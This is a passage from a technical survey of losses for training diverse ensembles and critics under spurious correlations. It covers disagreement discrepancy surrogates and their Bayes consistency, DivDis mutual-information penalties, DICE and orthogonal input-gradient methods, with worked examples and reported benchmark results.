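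Rosenfeld and Garg reject negated cross-entropy and D-BAT's penalty because neither has these two properties. They write D-BAT's penalty as

$$\log\!\left(1 + \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{c \neq y} e^{s_c}}\right),$$

which simplifies to $-\log(1-p_y)$. A model with probabilities of 36% for $y$ and 32% for each of two other classes shows that this is not an upper bound. The model agrees, yet its loss is 0.45, or 0.64 after dividing by $\log 2$.

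They then trained critics with all three losses, using the same random seeds and settings. Negated cross-entropy produced much smaller discrepancies than the other two. The logistic loss had the highest average discrepancy, while D-BAT's formula came fairly close and did very well on some of the shifts. They suggest training critics with both and keeping the better one when there is enough held-out data.

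### An example with three classes

The upper bound means that agreement guarantees a high logistic loss, but the loss can also be high when the model already disagrees. For example, a model with logits 1 for the reference class $y$ and 2 and −3 for the other two disagrees, giving 73% of its probability to the class with logit 2. The other two logits average −0.5, so the exponent is 1.5 and the loss is $\log(1+e^{1.5}) \approx 1.70$, leaving out the constant $1/\log 2$. Three equal logits give a lower loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

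The table compares this model with a tie and with a model that mildly agrees. The reference class comes first in each list of logits, and lower values are better.

| Loss | Disagrees (1, 2, −3) | Tie (0, 0, 0) | Agrees (0.5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated cross-entropy | −1.32 | −1.10 | −0.79 |
| Disagreement cross-entropy | 2.82 | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| Disagreement logistic loss | 1.70 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
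| $-\log(1-p_y)$ | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

Disagreement cross-entropy and the logistic loss both give the disagreeing model the worst score of the three because its logit of −3 pulls down the average in the logistic loss and adds a large $-\log p_c$ to the disagreement cross-entropy. The optimizer can lower either loss by raising that logit, even if there is good reason to rule out the third class. The other two losses depend only on $p_y$ and rank the three models correctly.

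This flaw could matter more for an ensemble than for a critic. Suppose each stacked image contains a digit and a photograph of a car, truck or frog. The first member classifies images using the digit, and the second is learning to use the photograph. When the digit indicates a car but the photograph shows a truck, a good second member predicts truck with high confidence and gives frog almost no probability. Both losses with the wrong ordering penalize it for giving frog such a low probability, but D-BAT's penalty does not.

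### Bayes consistency

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, asked whether minimizing these losses would maximize the disagreement discrepancy even under ideal conditions. Let $D(f)$ be the discrepancy of a model $f$, with the disagreement on unlabeled inputs multiplied by $\alpha$, and let $\hat{D}(f)$ be the surrogate objective, which is the source cross-entropy plus $\alpha$ times a disagreement loss. The surrogate is Bayes consistent if, for every pair of distributions and every sequence of models $f_n$,

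$$\hat{D}(f_n) \to \inf_f \hat{D}(f) \quad\text{implies}\quad D(f_n) \to \sup_f D(f).$$

In words, as models approach the best surrogate value, they also approach the largest true discrepancy. The definition allows the models to be any functions, so it ignores limits on data and network capacity. If a surrogate doesn't meet this definition, optimizing it perfectly with unlimited data can still fail to maximize the true discrepancy.

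Marchant and colleagues prove that disagreement cross-entropy and the disagreement logistic loss both fail when there are three or more classes. They fail on inputs that appear in both the source data and the unlabeled set and whose source label $y$ is also the first model's prediction. At such an input, the source term favors $y$ and the disagreement term favors any other class. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the source density to $\alpha$ times the unlabeled density at that input. The discrepancy counts predictions, so to maximize it, the second model must agree with the first when $\rho$ is above 1 and disagree when it is below 1.

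Minimizing the surrogate with disagreement cross-entropy gives $y$ a probability of $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and splits the rest evenly among the other $K-1$ classes, so $y$ can be the most likely class with much less than half of the probability. With ten classes and $\rho = 0.5$, $y$ gets 33% and every other class gets 7%. The model therefore agrees, even though the unlabeled inputs count twice as much as the source inputs at that point. The logistic loss has the same problem over a narrower range of $\rho$. The table shows the value of $\rho$ above which each surrogate's best model agrees; the correct value is always 1.

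| Number of classes | Disagreement cross-entropy, $1/(K-1)$ | Disagreement logistic loss, $K/(2K-2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Their replacement is

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = -\log(1 - p_y).$$

The new loss penalizes probability on $y$ and ignores how the model divides the remainder, as the count of agreements does. With two classes, all three losses are identical. Marchant and colleagues state that the new loss is Bayes consistent for any number of classes, but their proof has a gap for three or more. At $\rho = 0.8$, the surrogate is lowest when $p_y$ is 0.44, however the model divides the other 0.56. If one other class gets all of the 0.56, the model disagrees as it should. But if two other classes get 0.28 each, the model still predicts $y$ when it should disagree. The proof doesn't cover this second case because it assumes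 that a model predicting $y$ gives it more than half of the probability, which is certain only with two classes. The new loss therefore allows the right answer where the two older losses exclude it, but does not guarantee that answer.

The theorem about inconsistency covers only disagreement cross-entropy and the disagreement logistic loss. Marchant and colleagues don't include D-BAT's penalty in the theorem or the experiments, and say only that it lacks a formal guarantee. But the new loss is the same function that Rosenfeld and Garg wrote down for D-BAT. D-BAT's penalty also reduces to this function when the first member is certain of its class and that class is used for the comparison. D-BAT's algorithm uses the newest member's class instead, so its penalty matches the new loss only while the newest member still agrees with the first.

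For the main experiment, Marchant and colleagues reran Rosenfeld and Garg's code on 130 combinations of shift and model from 11 image datasets. The critic was a single linear layer on top of a frozen network. In almost 80% of the combinations, training the critic with the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than training it with the logistic loss. This contradicts the earlier ranking, in which the logistic loss beat the same formula, labeled there as D-BAT's loss. It is unclear why the rankings differ.

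A second experiment, on eight datasets, added disagreement cross-entropy to the comparison. The new loss found the largest discrepancy of the three losses in 87.5% of cases, and in every case when an attacker had altered half of the unlabeled images to make the error bound fail. A third experiment applied the shift test of Ginsberg and colleagues to heart disease records with five levels of severity. With ten patients from the shifted data, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect test) was 0.91 with the new loss, compared with 0.82 with disagreement cross-entropy.

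In all of these experiments, more disagreement counts as better, and none involved training an ensemble to find a second useful rule. Past some point, extra disagreement can just mean that a member is wrong more often. In an extreme case, Ginsberg and colleagues trained their second models for too long, and the models disagreed on nearly every input, whether or not it came from a shifted distribution. They therefore stop training once accuracy on held-out source data drops by more than 5%. Rosenfeld and Garg limit the problem by allowing only linear critics on features that the original network has already learned. Both precautions would work for ensembles too, although a linear member cannot recover a feature that the frozen network discarded.

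### Inputs that could come from either distribution

The inconsistency arises only where source and unlabeled inputs overlap, and some researchers doubt that a model should be pushed to disagree there. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that in this region, Rosenfeld and Garg's total loss falls if the critic agrees with the classifier on a source input, but also if it disagrees on a nearly identical unlabeled input. This conflict makes optimization unstable, and the critic can end up disagreeing more than it needs to. Mishra and Liu assume that the classifier makes no more errors in this region on the shifted data than on the source data, because it was trained on plenty of labeled examples there.

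Their remedy is to discount disagreement in the overlap:

1. Train a domain classifier, a separate model that predicts whether an input came from the source data or the unlabeled set.
2. For each unlabeled input $x$, record the probability $w(x)$ that the domain classifier gives to the unlabeled set.
3. Train the critic with each unlabeled input's disagreement loss multiplied by $w(x)$.

Inputs unlike anything in the source data have weights near 1 and keep their full loss, while inputs that look typical of the source data have weights near 0 and hardly affect the critic. Mishra and Liu obtained tighter error bounds than the original method on a range of real datasets, and the bounds remained reliable. The discount is meant to change which critic counts as best, so Marchant and colleagues partly miss the objective's purpose when they call it inconsistent too.

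For ensembles, the discount could ease D-BAT's problem when the two rules agree on some unlabeled inputs. Suppose the four-quadrant task has 100 source points and 100 unlabeled points, with the unlabeled points spread evenly over all four quadrants. The rules agree in the upper left and lower right, which hold all 100 source points and 50 unlabeled ones. An ideal domain classifier gives each unlabeled point there a weight of 50/150, or one third, which cuts its penalty by two thirds. In the other two quadrants, where the rules conflict, the weight is 1 and the penalty is unchanged. In the two-feature example with the same spurious ratio of 0.5 and a diversity weight of 1, the discount would raise the second member's probability for the correct source label from 67% to 86%.

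Mishra and Liu tested the discount on error bounds, not on ensembles, where it may be harder to use. A domain classifier detects whether an input looks like source data, not whether two rules agree on it. If every image from a new hospital has a slightly different tint, the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by color. All the weights are then close to 1 and the discount disappears, even if the rules agree on most of the images. With stacked images, the sets are instead hard to separate. Each digit and each photograph appears in both sets, and only the mismatched pairs are new, so the classifier has to learn the photographs, the harder feature, before it can tell the sets apart.

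## Penalizing mutual information between heads

D-BAT trains separate networks one after another. Lee and colleagues designed DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate") to train several heads of one network at the same time. DivDis penalizes mutual information between the heads, whereas D-BAT penalizes agreement.

### Opposite predictions from the same feature

They object to penalizing agreement because two functions can disagree everywhere and still use the same feature. For any two-class function, a second function can use the same feature to give the opposite answer on every unlabeled input. In the example of cows and camels, one function might label every animal on sand a camel while the other labels every animal on sand a cow, even though neither depends on the animal.

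The source labels rule out the reversed function on images like those in the training set, but not on unlabeled images that look different. On those images, a flexible network could follow the background rule in reverse. This is harmless only when the two rules conflict on every unlabeled input, which is the case D-BAT's proof covers.

Lee and colleagues train each pair of heads toward statistical independence on the unlabeled set, so that one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. A head that always predicts the opposite of another is as dependent on it as an exact copy would be, because in both cases one prediction determines the other.

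### Estimating the penalty from a batch

Mutual information compares how often two predictions occur together with how often they would if the heads were independent. Let $p_i(a \mid x)$ be the probability that head $i$ gives to class $a$ on input $x$. For a batch of $n$ unlabeled inputs, the estimator needs two kinds of average:

$$\bar p_{ij}(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} p_i(a \mid x_m)\,p_j(b \mid x_m), \qquad \bar p_i(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} p_i(a \mid x_m).$$

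The left one multiplies the two heads' probabilities on each input and then averages the products. The right one averages a single head's probabilities. The penalty is

$$I(h_i,h_j) = \sum_{a,b} \bar p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log\frac{\bar p_{ij}(a,b)}{\bar p_i(a)\,\bar p_j(b)}.$$

It is zero when the average of the products equals the product of the averages for every pair of classes, and positive otherwise.

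For example, suppose the batch in the four-quadrant task has one point from each quadrant and both heads are 90% confident. The first head follows the horizontal boundary. The table shows each head's probabilities for class 1.

| Input | First head (horizontal) | Second head (vertical) | Product | Product if the second head copies the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
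| Lower right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Upper right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Lower left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both cases. The vertical head also gives 0.25, and the other three pairs of classes match their products too, so its penalty is zero. The copy gives 0.41, and its penalty is 0.22 nats (the unit of mutual information with natural logarithms).

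Heads can reduce the penalty just by becoming less confident. Two heads that follow the same rule have a penalty of 0.69 when fully confident, but below 0.001 at 60% confidence. Daniels and colleagues point out that DivDis has no term to keep the heads confident, and they argue that heads can therefore settle on blends of two rules. The source labels force the heads to be confident, but only on inputs that resemble the source data.

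Their own method, ACE, picks the unlabeled inputs on which two heads already disagree most and trains the heads to give definite, opposite labels for them. They compared ACE with DivDis on the standard version of Waterbirds, measuring how well one head predicted the bird and the other the background. Bird accuracy was similar, at 91.0% for DivDis and 92.8% for ACE, but background accuracy was 72.9% for DivDis and 90.7% for ACE. The gap in background accuracy fits the argument about confidence, though the methods also differ in other ways.

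### Independence, not maximal disagreement

Suppose two heads are fully confident and each predicts both classes equally often. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the unlabeled inputs, their mutual information is

$$I = \log 2 + d\log d + (1-d)\log(1-d).$$

| Disagreement rate | Share of inputs for each matching pair (0,0 and 1,1) | Share for each differing pair (0,1 and 1,0) | Mutual information (nats) |
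|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The penalty is lowest at 50% disagreement, as Benoit and colleagues also note, and total disagreement is penalized as heavily as total agreement. The penalty therefore pushes heads toward disagreement only until they are independent. Its slope, $\log\frac{d}{1-d}$, is steep when the heads almost always agree, at −2.2 for 10% disagreement compared with only −0.4 for 40%. Above 50% the slope changes sign, and training pushes the heads back toward agreement.

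The 50% figure depends on how often each head predicts each class. Daniels and colleagues show that two independent heads with two classes disagree at a rate of

$$r^{*} = \bar p_1(0)\,\bar p_2(1) + \bar p_1(1)\,\bar p_2(0).$$

This equals one half whenever at least one of the heads is balanced. It is 18% if both heads predict class 1 only 10% of the time. It can also be well above one half, as in an experiment by Daniels and colleagues on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair color is the label and gender the spurious feature. In one version, the two rules disagreed on 75% of the unlabeled images, but the classes were so uneven that the rules were almost exactly independent. The correct pair of rules reaches a penalty of zero only if their disagreement rate equals $r^{*}$, so the composition of the unlabeled set matters for this penalty as it does for D-BAT's.

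With more than two classes, independence requires more disagreement. Two independent heads that each predict all ten digits equally often disagree on 90% of inputs. But if the second head always predicted the digit after the first head's prediction, the two would disagree on every input and get the maximum penalty.

In their chest X-ray experiment, Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabeled set so that half of the images showed a drain. A head that detects drains then predicts each class for half of the images, and a head independent of it disagrees with it half the time. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the classifier ranked patients with a collapsed lung above patients without one. DivDis raised the area slightly for sick patients without a drain, from 0.717 with an ordinary network to 0.737, and left it almost unchanged for those with a drain, at 0.902 compared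 with 0.904. Building the unlabeled set required knowing which images showed a drain, and a user may not have this information about the spurious feature.

### Keeping class frequencies near a prior

A head can also become independent of the others by predicting the same class for every unlabeled input, because a constant prediction has zero mutual information with any other head's predictions. In the four-quadrant task, if the unlabeled points lie only in the upper right and lower left, a flexible head could fit the source labels, predict class 1 in both of those quadrants, and receive no penalty.

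DivDis has an optional second term to prevent this. It compares each head's average prediction over the unlabeled batch with a chosen prior $\pi$, the class frequencies that the user expects there. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_i \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \bar p_i(a) \log \frac{\bar p_i(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

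With an even prior over two classes, the constant head gets a penalty of 0.69, while a head that predicts one class 60% of the time gets only 0.02. Lee and colleagues suggest using the source label frequencies as the prior if the unlabeled inputs are likely to have similar frequencies. The choice of prior wasn't critical on Waterbirds, where a prior of 10% for one class still gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

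The term constrains only a head's average prediction, so it does not prevent uncertain predictions on individual inputs. A head that gives each class a probability of 0.5 on every unlabeled input matches an even prior exactly and has no mutual information with any other head.

The full objective is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(h_i) + \alpha \sum_{i \ne j} I(h_i,h_j) + \beta \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_i \,\|\, \pi),$$

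where $\beta$ is the weight on the class frequencies. Each training step draws one labeled and one unlabeled batch and updates all the heads and the feature extractor together. This matters because of simplicity bias: the penalty reaches the extractor too, so it can lead the extractor to represent a feature that ordinary training would ignore. On the four-quadrant task, both heads first learned much the same boundary as an ordinary network, and their mutual information rose. After about 100 steps it began to fall and the heads moved apart.

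Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with and without the class-frequency term on six tasks with complete correlation. Four of them use pairs of attributes from CelebA. In another, MultiNLI, the model must tell whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of a word such as "never". The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

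| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird | background | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| MultiNLI | relation between sentences | negation words | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| CelebA | heavy makeup | big lips | 67.4 | 73.5 |
| CelebA | wavy hair | high cheekbones | 62.0 | 67.1 |
| CelebA | mouth slightly open | lipstick | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| CelebA | attractive | smiling | 69.3 | 68.5 |

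The term raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on four tasks and made no real difference on the other two. On Waterbirds, results without it varied by 4.7 points between runs, about the size of the gain, so the evidence for any one dataset is modest. Average accuracy over all groups changed by at most about a point. The lowest accuracy without the term was 62.0%, so the heads evidently did not collapse completely. On wavy hair, an ordinary network reached 71.9%, better than DivDis with or without the term.

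A user also has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. On the standard Waterbirds data, Lee and colleagues found that settings with high accuracy on held-out source data also had high worst-group accuracy, and they concluded that source labels were enough for tuning. But Daniels and colleagues found that, under complete correlation, DivDis's loss on held-out source data was uncorrelated with its test error. The results probably differ because about 5% of the standard Waterbirds source images break the correlation, so a head that has learned the bird scores better on held-out source data than one that has learned the background. Under complete correlation, the two heads score the same.

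### Batch size

D-BAT's penalty can be computed on a single input, but the mutual information penalty needs a batch. With a batch of one, the average of the products of the heads' predicted probabilities equals the product of their averages, so the penalty is zero whatever the heads predict.

Very small batches also make independent heads look related by chance. For two confident, balanced heads with two classes, this raises the mutual information estimated from $n$ inputs by about $1/(2n)$ nats on average. The error is 0.06 nats for 8 inputs and 0.008 for 64, the number of unlabeled inputs per step that Daniels and colleagues used on images and text. An error of 0.008 is small compared with the maximum possible value of 0.69.

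Datasets with more classes require much larger batches. Office-Home has 65 classes, so two heads have 4,225 possible pairs of predictions, and a batch of 64 leaves nearly all of them empty. If the classes are equally common and both heads are confident, the mutual information estimated from this batch would be about 3.0 nats if the heads were independent and about 3.6 if they were identical. Most of the penalty would come from chance, and it would distinguish poorly between the two cases.

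With large networks, a batch may not fit in memory. Programmers usually handle this by splitting the batch into smaller pieces, computing the gradient for each and adding the gradients up. This doesn't work for the mutual information penalty, because the mutual information of a batch is not the average over its pieces. In the first table, the horizontal and vertical heads have a penalty of zero on the four points together, but the two points where they agree and the two where they disagree each give a penalty of 0.22 when taken alone. Training on these pieces would penalize a pair of heads that is already independent.

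Daniels and colleagues had to work around this to train language models with up to a billion parameters. They first run the whole batch through the network and store the outputs, but not what is needed to compute gradients, so this step takes little memory. Then, for each piece of the batch in turn, they recompute the outputs with gradients, substitute them for the stored ones, and compute the penalty on the full batch. This gives the correct result but requires running every input through the network twice.

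### Adding more heads

Since the heads share an extractor, each extra head adds very few parameters. When Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the images made of four blocks, each extra head added 34 parameters to a network of about 3,400. A training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one, mainly because the network processes an unlabeled batch as well as a labeled one.

The computation for the penalty itself grows faster, with the square of both the number of heads and the number of classes. For each input, the code in Lee and colleagues' paper builds a table covering all pairs of heads and all pairs of classes before averaging. The table has 16 entries for two heads and two classes, 16,384 for 64 heads and two classes, and 25 million for five heads and 1,000 classes. The code also divides the total penalty by the square of the number of heads. A weight of $\alpha = 10$ therefore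 multiplies the average mutual information over pairs by 2.5 with two heads and by 4.75 with 20, so the weight needs retuning when the number of heads changes.

The benefit of adding heads depends on how many rules there are to learn. Lee and colleagues compared two heads with four on the four-block images, where each block predicts the label by itself. The best head's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.1% on the photographed house numbers and from 62.5% to 66.1% on the clothing. On the CIFAR-10 block it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, close to chance, so even four heads did not learn the hardest rule.

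Benoit and colleagues increased the number of heads from two to five on Waterbirds with complete correlation, deliberately using a second-best network to see if more heads could make up for it. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, a range smaller than the differences between runs. With 64 heads, DivDis became worse. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025), which uses diverging heads to detect outliers in unlabeled data, reports that accuracy rose with the number of heads at first and then leveled off. Its experiments use 10 heads.

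A large set of heads usually cannot all fit the labels and be independent of one another. On the four-quadrant task with evenly spread unlabeled points, the horizontal and vertical boundaries are the only independent pair of lines that fit the source data, so any third line must share information with at least one of them. If 20 heads split into ten copies of each boundary, their mutual information would average 0.33 nats per pair. Spreading them evenly between the two boundaries lowers the average to about 0.27, because the penalty rises steeply as two heads become near-copies. This would explain why Lee and colleagues' 20 linear heads spread over the whole range, even though two groups would have covered the two rules. The spread gives useful coverage when the heads are lines, but in a deep network the intermediate heads may be useless mixtures of rules.

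### Penalties that take the label into account

DivDis measures mutual information on unlabeled inputs, and the same penalty would fail on the source data. Two heads that both fit balanced binary labels perfectly also agree perfectly, so their mutual information is at its maximum of 0.69 nats, and they could reduce it only by getting some labels wrong.

Rame and Cord (2021), in *DICE*, avoid this conflict by penalizing only the information that two members share beyond the label. They write it as $I(Z_1; Z_2 \mid Y)$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the features that the two members extract from an input and $Y$ is its label. They want members to predict the same class using different features. If two members both respond to a background detail unrelated to the class, that detail can cause both to make errors at once. The penalty discourages this without penalizing the information about the class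 that both members share.

The features are long lists of numbers, so nobody can estimate the shared information from a table of counts. Rame and Cord train a separate small network, the discriminator, in alternation with the members:

1. Take the first member's features and the second member's features from the same image.
2. Take the first member's features from one image and the second member's from another image of the same class.
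3. Train the discriminator to tell these two sorts of pair apart, and train the members to make that harder.

If the discriminator succeeds, the members must share something specific to the image, since the class is the same in both kinds of pair. All pairs of members use the same discriminator. Training with this penalty alone was unstable, so the full method also compresses each member's features, removing information that does not help predict the class.

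On CIFAR-100, five networks trained this way matched the accuracy of seven trained independently. How much conditioning on the label contributed is less clear. With four members that shared their early layers, accuracy was 76.7% with independent training, 77.3% with the unconditional penalty, and 77.5% with the full method. The unconditional penalty produced equally diverse members, but each was a little less accurate, as expected.

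These results concern averaging members' predictions on familiar kinds of images. Rame and Cord did not test whether their penalty uncovers a second rule under complete correlation, where it has less information to use. When every training cow stands on grass, neither "cow" nor "grass" adds information once the label is known, so the penalty has to rely on variation within a class. For instance, two members that both detect grass may both respond to how green it is, and the discriminator could detect that shared response. This is also a reason to compare features instead of predictions, because confident, correct predictions hardly vary within a class.

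Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, first train a simple model, such as a shallow network, and assume it will pick up the spurious feature. They then train the final model with a penalty on the mutual information between the two models' predictions given the label. Their estimator resembles DivDis's, but it computes the averages separately for each label and first sharpens the probabilities so that they behave more like definite predictions. They trained with batches of 64 and checked the result on batches of 1,000, where the mutual information between definite predictions fell during training, whereas it rose with ordinary training.

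This penalty is zero, and no longer affects training, once both models predict every label correctly and with full confidence. It still had an effect on synthetic data in which either of two features separated the classes perfectly. The final network used both features, while an ordinary network relied on the simpler one. The penalty presumably acted on differences in confidence within each class.

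On the standard Waterbirds data, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 84.3% without any unlabeled inputs, though Vasudeva and colleagues chose its settings using a validation set with group labels. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 75.3%, but a rival method that retrains on a first model's errors reached 81.1%. Vasudeva and colleagues attribute the weaker CelebA result to the two features being similarly easy to learn. A shallow network learned hair color almost as well as gender (84.3% and 88.3%), so the simple model could not isolate gender, the spurious feature, for the final model to avoid.

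## Making input gradients orthogonal

The third penalty compares how members' outputs would change if an input changed slightly, whereas the agreement and mutual information penalties compare their predictions on unlabeled inputs. Two members can give the same answer on every training image while responding to different parts of it, so this comparison works on the training data and needs no unlabeled set.

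### What an input gradient shows

The input gradient of a member $f$ at an input $x$, written $\nabla f(x)$, has one entry per input coordinate, such as a pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the output rises as that coordinate increases, so an entry of zero means that a tiny change to that coordinate has no effect. The gradient points in the direction that raises the output fastest.

A linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ has the same gradient, $w$, at every input. On the four-quadrant task, the function $x_1$ gives the vertical boundary (class 1 where it is positive) and has gradient $(1, 0)$. The function $-x_2$ gives the horizontal boundary and has gradient $(0, -1)$. These gradients are orthogonal because their dot product is $1 \times 0 + 0 \times (-1) = 0$.

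Every line through the origin that fits the source labels has a gradient of the form $(a, -b)$, with $a, b \ge 0$. The dot product of two such gradients is $a_1a_2 + b_1b_2$, which is zero only if one line is vertical and the other horizontal. Requiring orthogonal gradients therefore selects exactly the two rules, without using any points from the unlabeled quadrants. A neural network's gradient varies across inputs, so the penalty is an average or sum over the training points.

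### Squared cosine and dot product

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, call two members $f$ and $g$ locally independent at $x$ if a small step in the direction that raises $g$ fastest leaves $f$ unchanged. That direction is $\nabla g(x)$, and for a small step size $\varepsilon$,

$$f\big(x + \varepsilon \nabla g(x)\big) - f(x) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla g(x).$$

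The change is zero when the gradients are orthogonal. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them. Local independence training penalizes its square, averaged over the $n$ training points:

$$A(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \cos^2\!\big(\nabla f(x_m), \nabla g(x_m)\big).$$

Teney and colleagues independently developed a similar penalty. They sum the plain dot product between members' input gradients over the training points, using the gradient of each member's highest class score. The table compares the two penalties at a single point.

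| Angle between gradients | Length of each gradient | Squared cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 2 | 0.25 | −2 |

The squared cosine depends only on the angle between the gradients and is lowest at 90°. The dot product also falls when the gradients get shorter, so ensemble members can reduce it by becoming less sensitive to all changes in the input. The dot product keeps falling beyond 90°, which favors opposed gradients over orthogonal ones. Teney and colleagues tried the cosine and several more elaborate measures, but none worked better than the dot product.

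### From orthogonal gradients to independent outputs

Ross and colleagues also derive their penalty from statistical independence. They consider adding a small Gaussian perturbation $\delta$ to a training input, where the coordinates of $\delta$ are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$.

1. For a small perturbation, each member's output changes by approximately $\nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$ and $\nabla g(x) \cdot \delta$.
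2. Both changes are weighted sums of the same Gaussian variables, so together they follow a joint Gaussian distribution.
3. Their covariance is $\sigma^2\, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla g(x)$, and their variances are $\sigma^2 \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$ and $\sigma^2 \lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert^2$.
4. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of $\cos(\nabla f(x), \nabla g(x))$.

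For joint Gaussian variables, zero correlation implies independence. As long as neither gradient is zero, the mutual information between the two changes is

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1 - \cos^2(\nabla f(x), \nabla g(x))\big).$$

This is 0 nats at 90° and 0.35 at 45°, and it grows without limit as the gradients line up.

Unlike DivDis's penalty, this one does not conflict with the labels on the source data. The labels fix the members' predictions at each training point but put much less restriction on how the outputs change around it.

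The members' predictions then separate as inputs move away from the training data. For an input $x$ near a training point $x_m$, the first-order expansion is

$$f(x) \approx f(x_m) + (x - x_m) \cdot \nabla f(x_m).$$

Fitting the labels makes the first term nearly the same for all members, and the penalty makes the second term differ. For example, the vertical member, $x_1$, and the horizontal member, $-x_2$, both output 1 at the training point $(1, -1)$. A step of $(0, 2)$ from there to $(1, 1)$ leaves the vertical member's output at 1 but lowers the horizontal member's to −1, which changes its prediction.

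The expansion is exact for these straight lines, but for a neural network it holds only near the training data, so it is of little use for inputs that differ greatly from that data. It also implies that the penalty fails if real inputs never differ from the training points in the directions where the gradients differ, because the predictions then never separate.

### Averaging locally independent members

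Ross and colleagues averaged the members of their ensembles instead of selecting one. On five public two-class datasets, they trained on the half of the points closest to the center of the data and tested on the rest. Compared with training the networks independently, making their input gradients orthogonal raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.87 to 0.96 on a radar dataset and from 0.92 to 0.96 on a mushroom dataset. On the other three, the area changed by 0.01 or less. When the data were split randomly into training and test sets, the gains were small or absent.

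They then predicted deaths in intensive care. Trained on over a million patient visits, the ensemble did no better than independently trained networks (both scored 0.750). With only 1,000 visits, it scored 0.711, compared with 0.684 for the independently trained networks. More rules fit a small sample, so the ensemble's members have more ways to disagree.

The gradients also showed that ordinary networks had learned to associate high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, with a slightly lower risk of death, which confused the clinicians who looked at the results. Creatinine tends to rise together with blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney trouble. When Ross and colleagues trained two members with orthogonal gradients, the members largely divided the main risk factors between them, and one associated high creatinine with a higher risk, as the clinicians expected.

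The penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training take about 1.5 times as long. It also depends on how each input is scaled, so all inputs must be on a common scale first. It worked inconsistently in networks whose units level off at high inputs, such as sigmoid units.

### Four blocks, four rules

Teney and colleagues mainly tested their method on the four-block images, on which 32 independently trained models had all learned only the MNIST digit. Each image combines a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a photographed house number 0 or 1 from SVHN, a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In the 51,200 training images, all four blocks match the label. Each of the four test sets has 10,240 images in which only one block matches the label and the other three are random, so a model must use the matching block to score above 50%.

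The models were small networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, applied directly to the pixels of images shrunk to 16 by 16. Teney and colleagues trained all the models in a set at the same time and recorded the best accuracy any of them reached on each test set. To see how much this network could learn from each block, they also trained it on images in which only that block was predictive. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

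| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one block predictive (upper bound) | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |
| 32 independent models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |

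With the penalty, each of the four blocks, including the cars and trucks, was learned by some of the models, but most models specialized in one block. For instance, the best model on the house numbers was close to chance on the digits and photographs. Training larger sets of models helped with the two hardest blocks, partly because a large share of the models still used the easier ones.

Teney and colleagues had to train the models together. When they trained them one after another, each new model used another pixel of the same digit and never used a different block. Such a model can have a gradient orthogonal to the first model's while still agreeing with its predictions. D-BAT avoids this problem when training sequentially because it compares predictions, so it would penalize that agreement.

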